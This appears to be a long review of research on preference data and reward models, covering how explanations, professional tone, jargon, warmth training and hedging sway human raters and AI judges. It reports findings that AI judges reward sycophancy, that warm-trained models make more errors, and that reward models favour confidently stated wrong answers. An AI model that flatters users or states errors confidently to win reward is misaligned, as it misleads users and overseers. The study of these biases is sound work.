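Hong and Roth tested whether explanations help people predict a model's answers to related questions. They showed 28 volunteers a yes/no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and asked them to predict GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. For example, the first question might be whether all birds fly, and the follow-up whether some birds do. When participants also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

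Participants' comments show how an explanation could help or mislead. One explanation mentioned that an American programme gives free or cheaper school lunches to eligible students. A participant inferred from the word "eligible" that few students are guaranteed lunch, and could apply that to the follow-up question. Another explanation made a memorable comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs. A participant took this to mean that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger. The comparison didn't determine the answer to the new question, and the prediction was wrong.

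This experiment measured how well people understood the model, not the subject. Someone could learn a correct fact about school lunches and still fail to predict what GPT-4 would say. A researcher could test understanding of the rice answer by asking readers whether pasta left out overnight is safe to reheat. The test would compare people who had read about the toxin with people who had seen only the storage limit, but none of these studies did anything like it.

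Hong and Roth also had AI judges make the predictions. Explanations written after the answer helped the judges about as much as step-by-step reasoning did. So for this purpose, an explanation's content seems to matter more than when the model wrote it.

### Why weak explanations can satisfy people

Psychologists found similar gaps between feeling informed and being informed long before language models existed. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. Participants then tried to write out, step by step, how a device works, and afterwards rated their understanding lower. They called this overestimate of one's own understanding the illusion of explanatory depth. Crawford and Ruscio (2021) found the same drop when people tried to explain political policies, but couldn't reproduce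 an earlier finding that explaining a policy makes people's views more moderate.

A rater who feels that an explanation makes sense may be overestimating how well they understand it, as people can before they try to explain how a zip works. If so, asking raters to write down why the answer holds before they choose might reveal gaps in the explanation. This is an extrapolation, because the original experiments tested what people thought they already knew, not how they judged someone else's explanation.

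In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) tested how people judge explanations. They wrote good and bad explanations of psychological findings, where the bad ones were mostly circular, and added an irrelevant sentence about the brain to some of the explanations. The extra sentence made the bad explanations more satisfying to people with no training and to students taking a neuroscience course, but not to experts. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues (2015) also found that superfluous neuroscience made explanations more appealing. Michael and colleagues (2013) tested the related claim that pictures of brains make an argument more convincing, but found little or no effect in a series of replications.

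The best-known experiment on empty reasons measured whether people granted a favour, not whether they believed a claim. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) had someone ask to go first at a photocopier. When the person had five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed with no reason given, 94% agreed when the person claimed to be in a rush, and 93% agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which only restates the request. With twenty pages, 24% agreed whether or not the request included the restatement, and 42% agreed when the reason was being in a rush.

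The twenty-page result contradicts the claim, often attributed to this study, that the word "because" is enough. Folkes (1985) repeated part of the experiment and found that compliance depended on the content of the reason, not just its form. The original result may still be relevant to preference labels, since a rater loses very little by choosing the wrong one of two chatbot answers. No study here has tested whether raters accept restatements more readily when less is at stake.

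### Explanation bias in AI judges

*BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "explanation bias" for an AI judge's tendency to favour answers with detailed explanations even when the details add nothing or contain errors. The researchers found this bias without setting out to look for it. Their system has a judge compare pairs of answers and explain its mistakes, and a larger model then reads these explanations and proposes biases that could account for the mistakes.

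To test a proposed bias, the larger model rewrites the wrong answer in each pair to appeal to that bias and leaves the right answer unchanged. The pairs come from JudgeBench, a set of 620 in which one answer is objectively correct and the other is subtly wrong. Qwen3-8B, a small model that judged without reasoning first, chose the wrong answer in 36.7% of the original pairs and 45.1% of the pairs rewritten for explanation bias. On reasoning problems, its error rate rose from 35.8% to 53.0%, slightly worse than guessing. In mathematics, it rose only from 27.9% to 32.1%.

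Rewriting seems to have rarely corrected wrong answers. In a check on a sample of biases, the share of pairs in which the two answers agreed rose by less than two percentage points.

Length is harder to rule out. When the larger model used the bias towards length instead, Qwen3-8B's error rate rose to 43.5%, most of the way to 45.1%. Lai and colleagues also shortened the rewritten answers to their original length, in a test with a mixture of biases and two other judges. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, rewriting had raised the error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%, and shortening brought it back down to 27.9%. Because some of the effect remained, they conclude that length isn't the key to it. But most of the effect had disappeared, and the cuts may have removed the added explanations too. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the judges' preference was for explanation itself.

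The names for the biases are also fairly loose. The list for one small judge includes both a preference for simpler explanations and a preference for more complex ones. The system accepts a bias if it raises the error rate by any amount, so some entries may be noise, though an increase of 8.4 points probably isn't.

Judges can also use explanations to assess answers more accurately. Zhu and colleagues gave three small commercial models the same mathematics problems that the students had seen. When the models could reason before deciding, they judged 85.0% of the solutions correctly from the final answer alone and 90.8% with the working. When they had to decide immediately, the working raised their accuracy from 55.0% to 84.8%. That gain is inflated, because the researchers chose problems on which an immediate judgement was wrong about half the time. Still, training a judge to ignore explanations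 would discard some information about whether an answer is correct.

### What a reader needs to catch an error

Readers can catch an error most easily when the explanation conflicts with something they can see or already know. In an example from Si and colleagues, ChatGPT had to argue against the true claim that Neptune has more than 13 moons. It wrote that Neptune has 14 known moons and that this contradicts the claim. A reader can see the mistake without knowing any astronomy, but has to read the sentence with some care.

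Seeing two opposing explanations can encourage that care. When Si and colleagues showed people ChatGPT's arguments both for and against each claim, people relied less on wrong explanations, though their overall accuracy was no better than with the Wikipedia passages. Disagreement between two answers can warn raters in a similar way. Someone who sees the full rice answer next to the false-number answer knows that at least one of the limits must be wrong for a given country. Both answers contain the same sentence about spores, so it won't help them decide which limit is wrong, and they have to look it up.

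Sources that are easy to consult can help people avoid being misled by persuasive explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking study in which participants had the evidence documents at hand. Explanations didn't increase over-reliance on the model compared with no explanation, and participants often used the evidence to spot explanations that were persuasive but misleading.

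Zhu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by rewriting the explanations. Adding new information helped AI raters catch errors, but changing the style or adding wording that matched the model's confidence did not. In mathematics, the researchers compared an explanation with the model's other attempts at the same problem and pointed out inconsistencies. For factual questions, they added the results of an outside fact-check.

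An explanation helps readers catch an error only if it is connected to the part of the answer that is wrong. "Ten days, because the cold stops bacteria from growing" gives a false reason for the number, and anyone who has found mouldy food in the fridge has grounds to doubt both. The false-number answer gives a true reason for a different piece of advice, so checking the reason only makes the answer look more reliable. If raters penalise the false reasons they notice and reward the true ones, training could favour wrong answers whose explanations are true but unrelated to the error.

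## Professional tone, formality and jargon

The full rice answer and the false-number answer both sound like a leaflet from a food-safety agency. An agency would normally check the figure before printing it, but a language model can produce the same tone without checking anything.

### Four qualities in one tone

People tend to call an answer professional when it is formal, neutral, technical and emotionally restrained. These qualities often occur together, but a writer can change one and leave the others alone:

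| Quality | Less of it | More of it |
|---|---|---|
| Formality | "The rice'll be fine for three or four days." | "The rice will remain safe for three to four days." |
| Neutrality | "The Americans sensibly allow three to four days, while the British fuss over 24 hours." | "The Americans allow three to four days, while the British allow 24 hours." |
| Technical vocabulary | "The toxin makes people vomit." | "The toxin is emetic." |
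| Emotional restraint | "I'm so sorry, but that rice isn't safe now!" | "That rice isn't safe now." |

Three of these changes don't alter the claims, so they affect only surface style unless they make the answer easier or harder to use. Neutrality is a partial exception, because "sensibly" and "fuss" add a judgement that could be right or wrong.

Professionals combine these qualities in different ways. A doctor can give bad news formally and sympathetically, and a mechanic can explain a fault using both slang and technical terms. None of the four determines how certain an answer sounds. For example, "The evidence does not support a precise limit" is formal but expresses doubt.

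### What the register offers a reader

Technical terms can make an answer more precise. "Spores" names the form of a bacterium that survives cooking, whereas "germs" suggests something that cooking kills. A reader can also look the term up. But "emetic" tells most people less than "makes people vomit", and for a caterer who knows both, it only makes the sentence shorter.

A restrained tone can show respect, because the writer doesn't presume to know how the reader feels or praise them for asking. Sycophancy lacks this restraint. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested it with rewritten pairs of answers, in which one answer agreed more eagerly with an opinion in the prompt, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. AI judges chose the more sycophantic answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. A developer who relies on AI judges could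 therefore train a model to flatter users who don't particularly want flattery.

A professional tone can also falsely suggest expertise and care. It is reasonable to trust formal technical prose a little more when a person wrote it, because people usually need training to write it fluently and organisations often edit formal documents before publishing them. "Refrigerated rice remains suitable for consumption for ten days" sounds better researched than "I reckon you've got about ten days", but both give the same wrong limit. Unfamiliar words can also hide errors, since someone who doesn't know what "emetic" means won't notice if an answer calls the toxin "diuretic".

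### Different raters, different tastes

Preferences about tone differ between datasets. Movva and colleagues found that in PRISM, answers with a neutral, formal tone that avoided inflammatory or partisan language won 9 percentage points more often, with length held equal. On Reddit, answers with informal language or slang won 7 points more often.

The subject matter may explain part of the difference. The PRISM researchers encouraged people to discuss contentious topics such as abortion and religion, where a partisan answer is likely to annoy many of them. PRISM raters disliked answers that asserted definite opinions (−8 points), but they disliked answers that refused to express any view on a controversial topic even more (−14). The setting may also matter, because Reddit users were voting on comments by other people, in communities with their own habits of speech.

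To compare the datasets directly, Movva and colleagues had a language model label 10,000 pairs from each dataset for the same set of features. One feature was an informal, expressive tone, such as jokes, exclamations or emojis. Chatbot Arena voters strongly preferred this tone, but PRISM raters disliked it, and this was the largest effect of any feature in the comparison. Arena voters also like headings and lists, so liking an orderly layout doesn't imply liking formal language.

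None of these features isolates formality. The PRISM feature combines it with neutrality, and the feature in the direct comparison combines informality with emotional expression. A PRISM rater who disliked an answer full of exclamation marks might have been happy with contractions and everyday words.

### Mixing datasets with opposite tastes

Developers often combine several preference datasets to train one model. Movva and colleagues warn that conflicting preferences in the combined data may cancel out or affect the model in unexpected ways, because standard RLHF doesn't represent disagreement between groups of raters.

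As a simplified example of cancellation, suppose formal answers win 54.5% of the PRISM pairs that differ in formality and 46.5% of the Reddit pairs, so they lead informal answers by 9 points in PRISM and trail by 7 on Reddit. In an equal mix of the two, formal answers would win 50.5% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward model that learns one general effect from this mix would add only 0.02 points to the score for formality, compared with 0.18 from PRISM alone. With nine Reddit pairs for every PRISM pair, formal answers would win 47.3% of the time and formality would subtract 0.11 points. The assistant's tone would depend on the relative sizes of the datasets, which the developer may have chosen for unrelated reasons.

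When the effects cancel, the reward model favors neither formal nor informal answers for tone alone, so the policy's tone can shift as a side effect of rewarding other traits. For example, if informal answers in the mixture also tend to be more direct, rewarding directness could make the policy more casual. The penalty for moving away from the starting model would limit this shift but wouldn't necessarily prevent it.

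A reward model scores a response together with its prompt, so it may learn to reward different tones for different prompts. Ideally, it would learn to favour neutral language for questions about abortion and casual language for questions about a flatmate's dirty dishes. But it could also learn from an accidental difference between the datasets. If most of the Reddit prompts were long personal stories and most of the PRISM prompts were short questions, the model might learn to reward slang whenever a prompt is long, even in a reply to someone writing about a bereavement.

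### Jargon

Bharadwaj and colleagues define jargon as specialised terminology used even when it isn't necessary. In their example, the plain answer is that exercise "helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight". The rewritten answer uses the terms "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis for BMI normalization".

In the sample of 2,500 training pairs, the answer with jargon was labelled as the better one in 54.4% of the pairs where only one answer contained jargon, which is a weak preference. If there were 500 such pairs, chance alone would produce a share at least this far from 50% about one time in twenty. The figure is also poor evidence of what people like, because most labels in the original version of this collection came from another reward model.

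On the rewritten pairs, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time and chose the version with jargon much more often than people did. The likeliest explanation is that the reward models leaned towards jargon and people leaned away from it. If a model and a group of people choose independently, they can disagree on more than half the pairs only when one mostly prefers jargon and the other mostly prefers plain language. For example, with invented rates of choosing jargon of 70% for the model and 35% for people, they would disagree on 56% of pairs.

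Jargon was more strongly associated with winning in the training data than in people's choices between the rewritten pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that rewriting makes jargon stand out, whereas in ordinary answers it appears alongside other features that affect the choice. Like length, jargon may be a sign of quality in ordinary answers but not when a rewriter has added it.

However, the rewrites changed content as well as style. "Adipocyte lipolysis" means the breakdown of fat in fat cells, a mechanism missing from the plain answer, and "BMI normalization" is a stronger claim than helping someone maintain a healthy weight. The judges were also crowd workers, and a cardiologist asking about a patient might find the technical version of an answer quicker to read.

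### Training a model to be warm

Developers worried about the false authority of a professional tone could train models to sound like a friend instead. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested how this affects accuracy in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 3,667 ChatGPT replies from conversations that users had shared and had GPT-4o make each one warmer without changing its content. They then fine-tuned five models, ranging from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

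The original and warm models answered questions on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. GPT-4o marked the answers, and the researchers checked a sample of its marks against human ones. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the model and task. The warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average, and the gap depended on what else the user's message contained:

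| What the message added to the question | Extra errors by warm models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 points |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
| A false belief about the answer | 11.0 points |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

These estimates come from several regressions, so small differences between the rows may not mean much. They are also well below the headline figure in the Oxford Internet Institute's announcement of the study, where Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) described the warm models as "up to 30% less accurate". That figure is an upper limit, not a typical result.

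The researchers ruled out several other explanations. The warm models gave shorter answers, but controlling for length reduced the average gap only to 7.0 points. The warm models also scored about the same as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Three models trained on "cold" rewrites of the same replies did about as well as the originals or slightly better. Instructing models to be warm, without further training, also tended to increase errors, but less consistently.

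The rewrites changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show that informal language causes errors. A preprint of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), includes the instructions for GPT-4o, which had to write like the user's "closest and most supportive friend". This meant using contractions, an informal style and the word "we", but also reassuring users and validating their feelings. A model that learns to validate feelings might also validate beliefs, which would explain why false beliefs and sadness widened the gap. This can't be the whole explanation, because the warm models also made more errors on plain trivia questions.

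One of the preprint's sample answers shows a different kind of error, in which a warm model's chatty style seems to have led it to add a false detail. Asked where Yves Saint Laurent was born, the model correctly named Oran in Algeria, then added as a "fun fact" that his family moved to France when he was six months old. In fact, he grew up in Oran and left for Paris in his late teens.

To isolate the effect of informality, researchers could train one model on formal, sympathetic answers and another on casual answers with no sympathy or reassurance. If informality were the problem, the second model would make more errors.

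The cold models come closest to a professional tone in this study, since they were trained on direct, concise and emotionally neutral answers. Two of the three performed much like the originals, and the third improved slightly. Emotional restraint therefore seems to have avoided the loss of accuracy that came with warmth, without reliably making models more accurate.

It is also unclear whether warmth has to come with this drawback. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of "warm but honest" disagreement, such as responses from skilled therapists. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) report that warmth training makes models more vulnerable to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). The Oxford models, however, refused harmful requests about as often as before. To make warm models less vulnerable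 to jailbreaks, Cheung and Yang use training data that pairs disagreeable users with warm, calming replies, so that a model doesn't learn warmth only from pleasant conversations.

### Conversational chatbots and false health claims

A friendly style can also change how much people believe. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar describe an online experiment with 477 people who thought they were testing a new health assistant. Each participant chose a question from a prepared set and received an answer containing misinformation. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, Penn State's report on the study). Participants who saw a highly conversational version trusted the assistant more than those who saw a less conversational one.

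Liao and Sundar attribute this to what they call the negative machine heuristic, the assumption that machines are mechanical and cannot make subjective judgements or detect emotions. A conversational style made people less likely to assume this, and so less wary.

This is evidence against the idea that people believe whatever sounds most official. But an assistant with few conversational cues may seem robotic rather than professional. The study also measured trust only in an assistant that gave false information. If a conversational style raises trust in true answers by the same amount, it makes people more trusting in general without making them worse at telling true from false.

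The researchers also tested whether checking reduces misplaced trust. Some participants saw a small warning icon, some had to click a verification button before continuing, some could choose whether to click it, and some had no such option. Trust fell only among people who clicked, and nearly half of those given the choice did so. They may have been more sceptical to begin with, so the compulsory button provides better evidence that checking itself had an effect.

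### How much personality people want

Rahman and Desai (2025), in *Vibe Check*, tested whether people prefer a moderate tone to either extreme. At Northeastern University, they had 150 American adults spend up to ten minutes planning a day in New York with an assistant built on GPT-4o. The assistant's instructions set five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability) all low, all medium or all high, and 50 people used each version.

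The medium version scored higher than the low one on all six ratings: intelligence, enjoyment, human-likeness, trust, likeability and willingness to use such an assistant. It scored clearly higher than the high version only on intelligence and likeability. The average intelligence ratings were 3.88 for low, 4.31 for medium and 3.82 for high out of 5, although all three versions ran on the same model. The average trust ratings were 5.30 for low, 5.79 for medium and 5.52 for high out of 7, and the difference between medium and high could be due to chance.

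Infobae, an Argentine news site, reports that participants found the low version flat and the medium one socially present but professionally solid. When asked about cultural activities in Manhattan, the low version gave a direct list, the medium one added some context, and the high one used effusive language such as "cultural playground".

The low version's instructions made it low in conscientiousness and emotional stability as well as extraversion. Most people would want a professional to be careful and calm, so the low version shouldn't be treated as the professional one. A better test would keep those two traits high and change only how sociable the assistant is.

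People also gave higher ratings when the assistant's personality was closer to their own. The correlations were modest, between 0.23 and 0.30, and most could not be distinguished from chance once the researchers accounted for which version each person had used. Participants' own traits were closest to the medium version on average, so the higher ratings may largely reflect a preference for a moderate assistant rather than a similar one.

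Rahman and Desai measured what people thought of the assistant but not the quality of its travel plans. The better-liked version also did not help more people finish. Of its 50 users, 41 completed every planning step in time, compared with 44 for the low version and 45 for the high version. These differences are small enough to be chance, but a preference label from these users would have reflected the higher ratings and not the quality of the plans.

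## How expressions of uncertainty are rewarded and penalised

Of the four rice answers, only the two-country answer expresses any doubt, and the doubt is justified because American and British advice differ. But an answer can also sound unsure because the model words everything that way, or because it avoids making a definite claim. A rater who reads one cautious sentence often can't tell which reason applies.

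### Kinds of caution

Uncertainty is calibrated when the stated confidence matches how often such claims turn out to be true. A model that calls ten claims "probable" and is right about eight of them is calibrated if readers take "probable" to mean roughly 80%. Other kinds of caution can look similar:

- Habitual hedging puts the same doubt on everything. If a model writes "I could be wrong, but" before the storage limit for rice and also before the boiling point of water, the phrase tells the reader nothing about either.
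- Evasion leaves out the answer. "That depends on many factors, so please consult a food-safety professional" can't be wrong, because it gives no limit.
- Refusing an opinion doesn't require any uncertainty about the facts. Asked whether the British limit is too strict, a model may know the evidence on both sides and still decline to take one.

A clarifying question, such as which country the user lives in, also delays the answer, but the reply may remove the doubt.

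A model's probabilities can be calibrated even when its wording isn't. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) imagines a model that has 70% confidence in each of 50 trivia answers and gets 35 right. If it words all 50 as "The answer is X", readers get no warning about the 15 errors. The essay has no data of its own, and its claim that truth has no influence on the reward is too strong, because raters catch some errors and newer reward models usually score a right answer above a wrong one with the same wording. The distinction between probabilities and wording still matters for preference data because raters see only the wording.

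### What one comparison leaves out

If a model calls ten claims "probable" and eight are true, its hedges are accurate as a group, but a rater who sees only one of the claims cannot tell. The rater sees an unnecessary hedge if the claim is true and an error if it is false. A rater who knows that a claim is true should even prefer the version without the hedge, since OpenAI's ranking of outcomes puts a confident right answer above a hedged one.

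Many comparisons together could teach a model when to hedge, but only if raters catch most errors. Suppose each pair contains the same claim with and without a hedge, and the rater picks the hedged version only after noticing that the claim is false. Let *p* be the probability that this kind of claim is true and *c* the probability that the rater notices an error. Then

$$P(\text{plain version wins}) = 1 - c(1 - p)$$

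If raters notice every error, the hedged version wins more often than the plain one for any kind of claim that is false more than half the time. If they notice 60% of errors, the claims have to be false more than 83% of the time for the hedged version to win more often. If they notice half or fewer, the hedged version never wins more often, however unreliable the claims are.

Even with perfect raters, this produces a cut-off for hedging, so a claim with a 55% chance of being true would be stated as plainly as one with a 99% chance.

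A different kind of score can reward graded confidence, even one claim at a time. Under the Brier score, a model states a confidence *s* between 0 and 1 and receives a penalty of (1 − *s*)² if the claim is true and *s*² if it is false. For claims that are true 70% of the time, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 0.7, 0.30 for stating 1 and 0.25 for stating 0.5, so the model minimises its penalty by stating a confidence that matches how often the claims are true. However, ordinary preference labels include neither the numerical confidence nor the checked outcome that this score requires.

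### Early evidence that doubt loses

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether confident wording hides errors from raters. They had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under hidden instructions. One asked for authoritative, persuasive answers, and another for cautious, uncertain ones. Crowd workers then marked errors in the answers, and the researchers marked a subset of the answers themselves as a stricter standard.

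Crowd workers missed more factual errors in the assertive answers than in the cautious ones. They reported a higher rate of factual errors in the cautious answers than in the models' ordinary answers, although the researchers found a lower one. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. The crowd workers' results support using a low value of *c* for confident answers in the formula above, although the researchers knew what they were testing when they made the judgements used as the standard.

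Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that either could influence the other, because raters may perceive a good answer as more assertive. The cautious instruction also told models to be "defensive" and to write as if they didn't know the topic. Refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%. The researchers excluded refusals from the analysis of missed errors, but the remaining answers probably still contained much habitual hedging and evasion, which raters have good reason to mark down.

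Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for the source of models' confident wording. They compared plain statements ("It's Nouakchott") with strengthened ones ("I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott") and weakened ones ("I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott"). An open reward model from the OpenAssistant project scored such wordings in response to questions about capital cities:

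| Wording | Average score |
|---|---|
| Plain | 4.03 |
| Strengthened | 0.82 |
| Weakened | −1.86 |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between plain and weakened wording predicts that the plain version would win more than 99% of the time.

The datasets behind this reward model showed a much smaller effect. Weakened wording appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones, and weakened texts won about 9% less often than plain ones. The two measurements aren't directly comparable, because answers in ordinary pairs differ in many other ways that can outweigh a hedge. Strengthened wording was also slightly more common in rejected texts, so Zhou and colleagues describe the labels as biased against expressions of uncertainty, with no matching bias towards expressions of certainty.

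In a third early study, *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) used numbers instead of phrases, adding random confidence scores to answers in a standard test set for reward models. The reward models consistently favoured an answer with a confidence score of 7 to 10 out of 10 over an otherwise identical copy with a score of 0 to 3, whether the answer was good or bad.

One of the models tested, ArmoRM, produced most of the labels in the original Skywork collection. Reward models trained on those labels may have learned its preference for confidence, but this is uncertain because ordinary answers rarely end with a confidence score.

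### Rewarding confidence only on good answers

Leng and colleagues tried two corrections. The first trains the reward model further, so that it gives a chosen answer more points with high confidence and a rejected answer more points with low confidence. The second leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward during training. If *r* is the score of the answer without its confidence statement, *a* is a running average of recent scores, and *s* is the stated confidence from 0 to 1, the new reward is

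$$r + 2(r - a)(s - 0.5)$$

Suppose the average is 1. An answer that scores 2 gets 2.8 if it claims 90% confidence and 1.2 if it claims 10%. An answer that scores 0 gets −0.8 with 90% confidence and 0.8 with 10%.

The formula simplifies to *a* + 2*s*(*r* − *a*), so the reward is linear in *s*. A policy therefore maximises its expected reward by stating full confidence when its expected score is above average and no confidence when it is below. Unlike the Brier score, the formula creates no incentive to state an intermediate confidence such as 70%. It also depends on the reward model's score, not on whether the answer is true. If the reward model scores the false-number answer above average for its layout and tone, the formula increases that answer's reward for sounding certain.

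Both corrections nevertheless improved calibration in most tests. The researchers measured this with expected calibration error. They grouped answers by stated confidence, compared each group's average confidence with the share that was right, and averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. On school mathematics problems with step-by-step reasoning, a small Llama 3 model had the following results:

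| Training | Correct | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 54.8% | 43.7 points |
| Ordinary reward | 73.9% | 25.7 points |
| Adjusted reward | 76.4% | 15.5 points |

Ordinary training also reduced calibration error here, but this is compatible with the claim that it makes models overconfident. If a model is overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. On that assumption, average stated confidence rose from about 98% before training to nearly 100% afterwards, and calibration error fell because the model solved more problems. With the adjusted reward, average stated confidence was about 92%.

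Leng and colleagues state that ordinary training worsened calibration, but in their results for Llama 3, calibration error fell in nine of twelve comparisons. For the other model, Mistral 7B, it rose slightly in most comparisons. So a developer who looks only at calibration error could miss a model's growing tendency to sound certain.

### Hedged right answers against plain wrong ones

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, provide the most useful recent test because they checked doubt against correctness. They took questions with known answers from four collections, covering school mathematics, academic subjects, trivia and a mixture of reasoning tasks. They scored right and wrong answers both plainly and with a hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". If *C* is a correct answer, *I* an incorrect one and *U* the added uncertainty, a good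 reward model should produce this order:

$$r(C) \ge r(C+U) \ge r(I+U) \ge r(I)$$

This matches OpenAI's ranking, except that it has no place for declining to answer.

The first inequality allows a reward model to penalise a hedge on a right answer, but a hedged right answer should still beat an unhedged wrong one. Across five reward models and four collections, its win rate ranged from 24.4% to 77.7%. In 15 of the 20 combinations, the unhedged wrong answer won more often.

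The table gives simple averages over the four collections. "Before" and "after" refer to an edit that the researchers made to each reward model.

| Reward model | Accuracy lost through a hedge, before | Hedged right beats plain wrong, before / after | Hedged wrong beats plain wrong, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (OpenAssistant) | 9.4 points | 40% / 49% | 34% / 46% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 points | 28% / 60% | 5% / 60% |
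| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 points | 53% / 74% | 13% / 64% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 points | 52% / 75% | 26% / 70% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 points | 46% / 72% | 5% / 60% |

DeBERTa, the reward model that Zhou and colleagues tested, lost the least accuracy, but only because its accuracy was about 50% even without a hedge. Skywork-Llama-8B led a major reward-model leaderboard when Fein and colleagues wrote their paper, but a hedge lowered its accuracy from about 73% to 46%, slightly worse than guessing.

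In the last column before the edit, where both answers were wrong, four of the five models chose the confident error at least 74% of the time on average, and two did so about 95% of the time. A policy trained on these scores would score higher by stating its errors confidently. In the only exception among the 20 combinations, AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred the hedged wrong answer on trivia 63% of the time.

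### Removing the hedge from the score

The edit works inside the reward model. Before it gives a score, a reward model turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, which a final step converts into the reward. Fein and colleagues collected these lists for answers with and without a hedge, averaged each group, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction, **p**, that roughly represents hedging. They then removed the part of each new list, **h**, that lies along this direction:

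$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h} - \alpha(\mathbf{p} \cdot \mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

When α is 1, the edit removes that part completely. For example, if there were only two numbers and hedging affected only the first, (3, 4) would become (0, 4), and the final step would calculate the reward from (0, 4). The method needs no retraining, and 500 questions from each collection (1,172 for the mixed reasoning tasks) were enough to find the direction.

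After the edit, hedging a right answer lowered accuracy by at most 1.8 points on average, and in two models slightly raised it. Hedged right answers beat unhedged wrong ones in 17 of the 20 combinations. The three exceptions were in DeBERTa and the smallest Skywork model, neither of which was good at telling right answers from wrong ones to begin with.

The edited models' preference for hedges also depended on whether they could identify the right answer. When a reward model could rank the plain right answer above the wrong one, it still preferred the right answer without a hedge in 55% to 77% of cases. When it couldn't, it preferred the hedged version in 18 of the 20 combinations. This is closer to calibrated uncertainty than a uniform bonus for caution would be, because the reward models preferred hedges mainly on questions they got wrong.

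Statements of confidence were harder to correct. The researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to right answers, then measured how strongly each reward model's preference among these versions correlated with whether the model could pick out the right answer unaided. A useful reward model would favour "high" on the questions it can answer. At full strength, the edit raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B and from 0.27 to 0.10 for AllenAI-Llama-8B.

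Those two models started with the highest correlations, so the edit probably removed useful information along with the bias. At half strength, the edit raised the correlation to 0.33 for both Skywork-Qwen-8B and AllenAI-Llama-8B and left the other three models almost unchanged. A developer would therefore need questions with known answers to choose the right strength for each reward model.

After the hedging edit, average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a broad test of reward models, stayed at about 70%. On the 257 pairs where the original and edited models disagreed, GPT-5.1 rated the edited models' choices as more uncertain, at 3.29 out of 10 compared with 2.40 for the original models' choices. This suggests the edit affects more than one stock phrase.

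It also compressed some of the rewards. In one Skywork model, the average gap between good and bad answers on this test shrank from 20.2 points to 5.2. In training, the penalty for drifting from the starting model would then weigh nearly four times as much relative to that gap, unless the developer rescaled the penalty or the rewards.

Fein and colleagues applied the same method to other biases, with mixed success. Their newer reward models penalised length. AllenAI-Llama-8B chose a right answer over a wrong one 81% of the time when the right answer was concise and 56% when it was verbose. The method raised the 56% to 76%. For sycophancy, the method found no clean direction to remove. When it made the reward models agree less with users' wrong suggestions, it usually made them agree less with right ones too.

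All the main comparisons used questions with checkable answers. Nobody trained a policy on the scores after the hedging edit, so it is unknown whether such a policy would learn to hedge where it is likely to be wrong or simply to hedge more.

### Datasets that seem to disagree

In everyday preference data, whether raters reward or penalise caution depends partly on the kind of caution. Movva and colleagues found that in HH-RLHF, answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question won 14 percentage points less often, with length held equal. Answers that gave direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question won 7 points more often. On Reddit, definitive, unqualified answers won 8 points more often.

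People in PRISM disliked definitive opinions (−8 points), but on that dataset's contentious topics, they may have disliked partisan answers without wanting more doubt about the facts. In Community Alignment, answers that depended on the user's preferences and circumstances did about as well as definitive recommendations (a 1-point difference).

The HH-RLHF figure combines honest doubt with evasion, so it can't show which one raters disliked. Movva and colleagues warn that a reward model may learn to avoid uncertainty altogether, even though raters may only have wanted a helpful answer where one was possible. Because the analysis left out questions with objectively correct answers, none of these figures shows how raters treat warranted doubt about a fact.

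### When guessing pays

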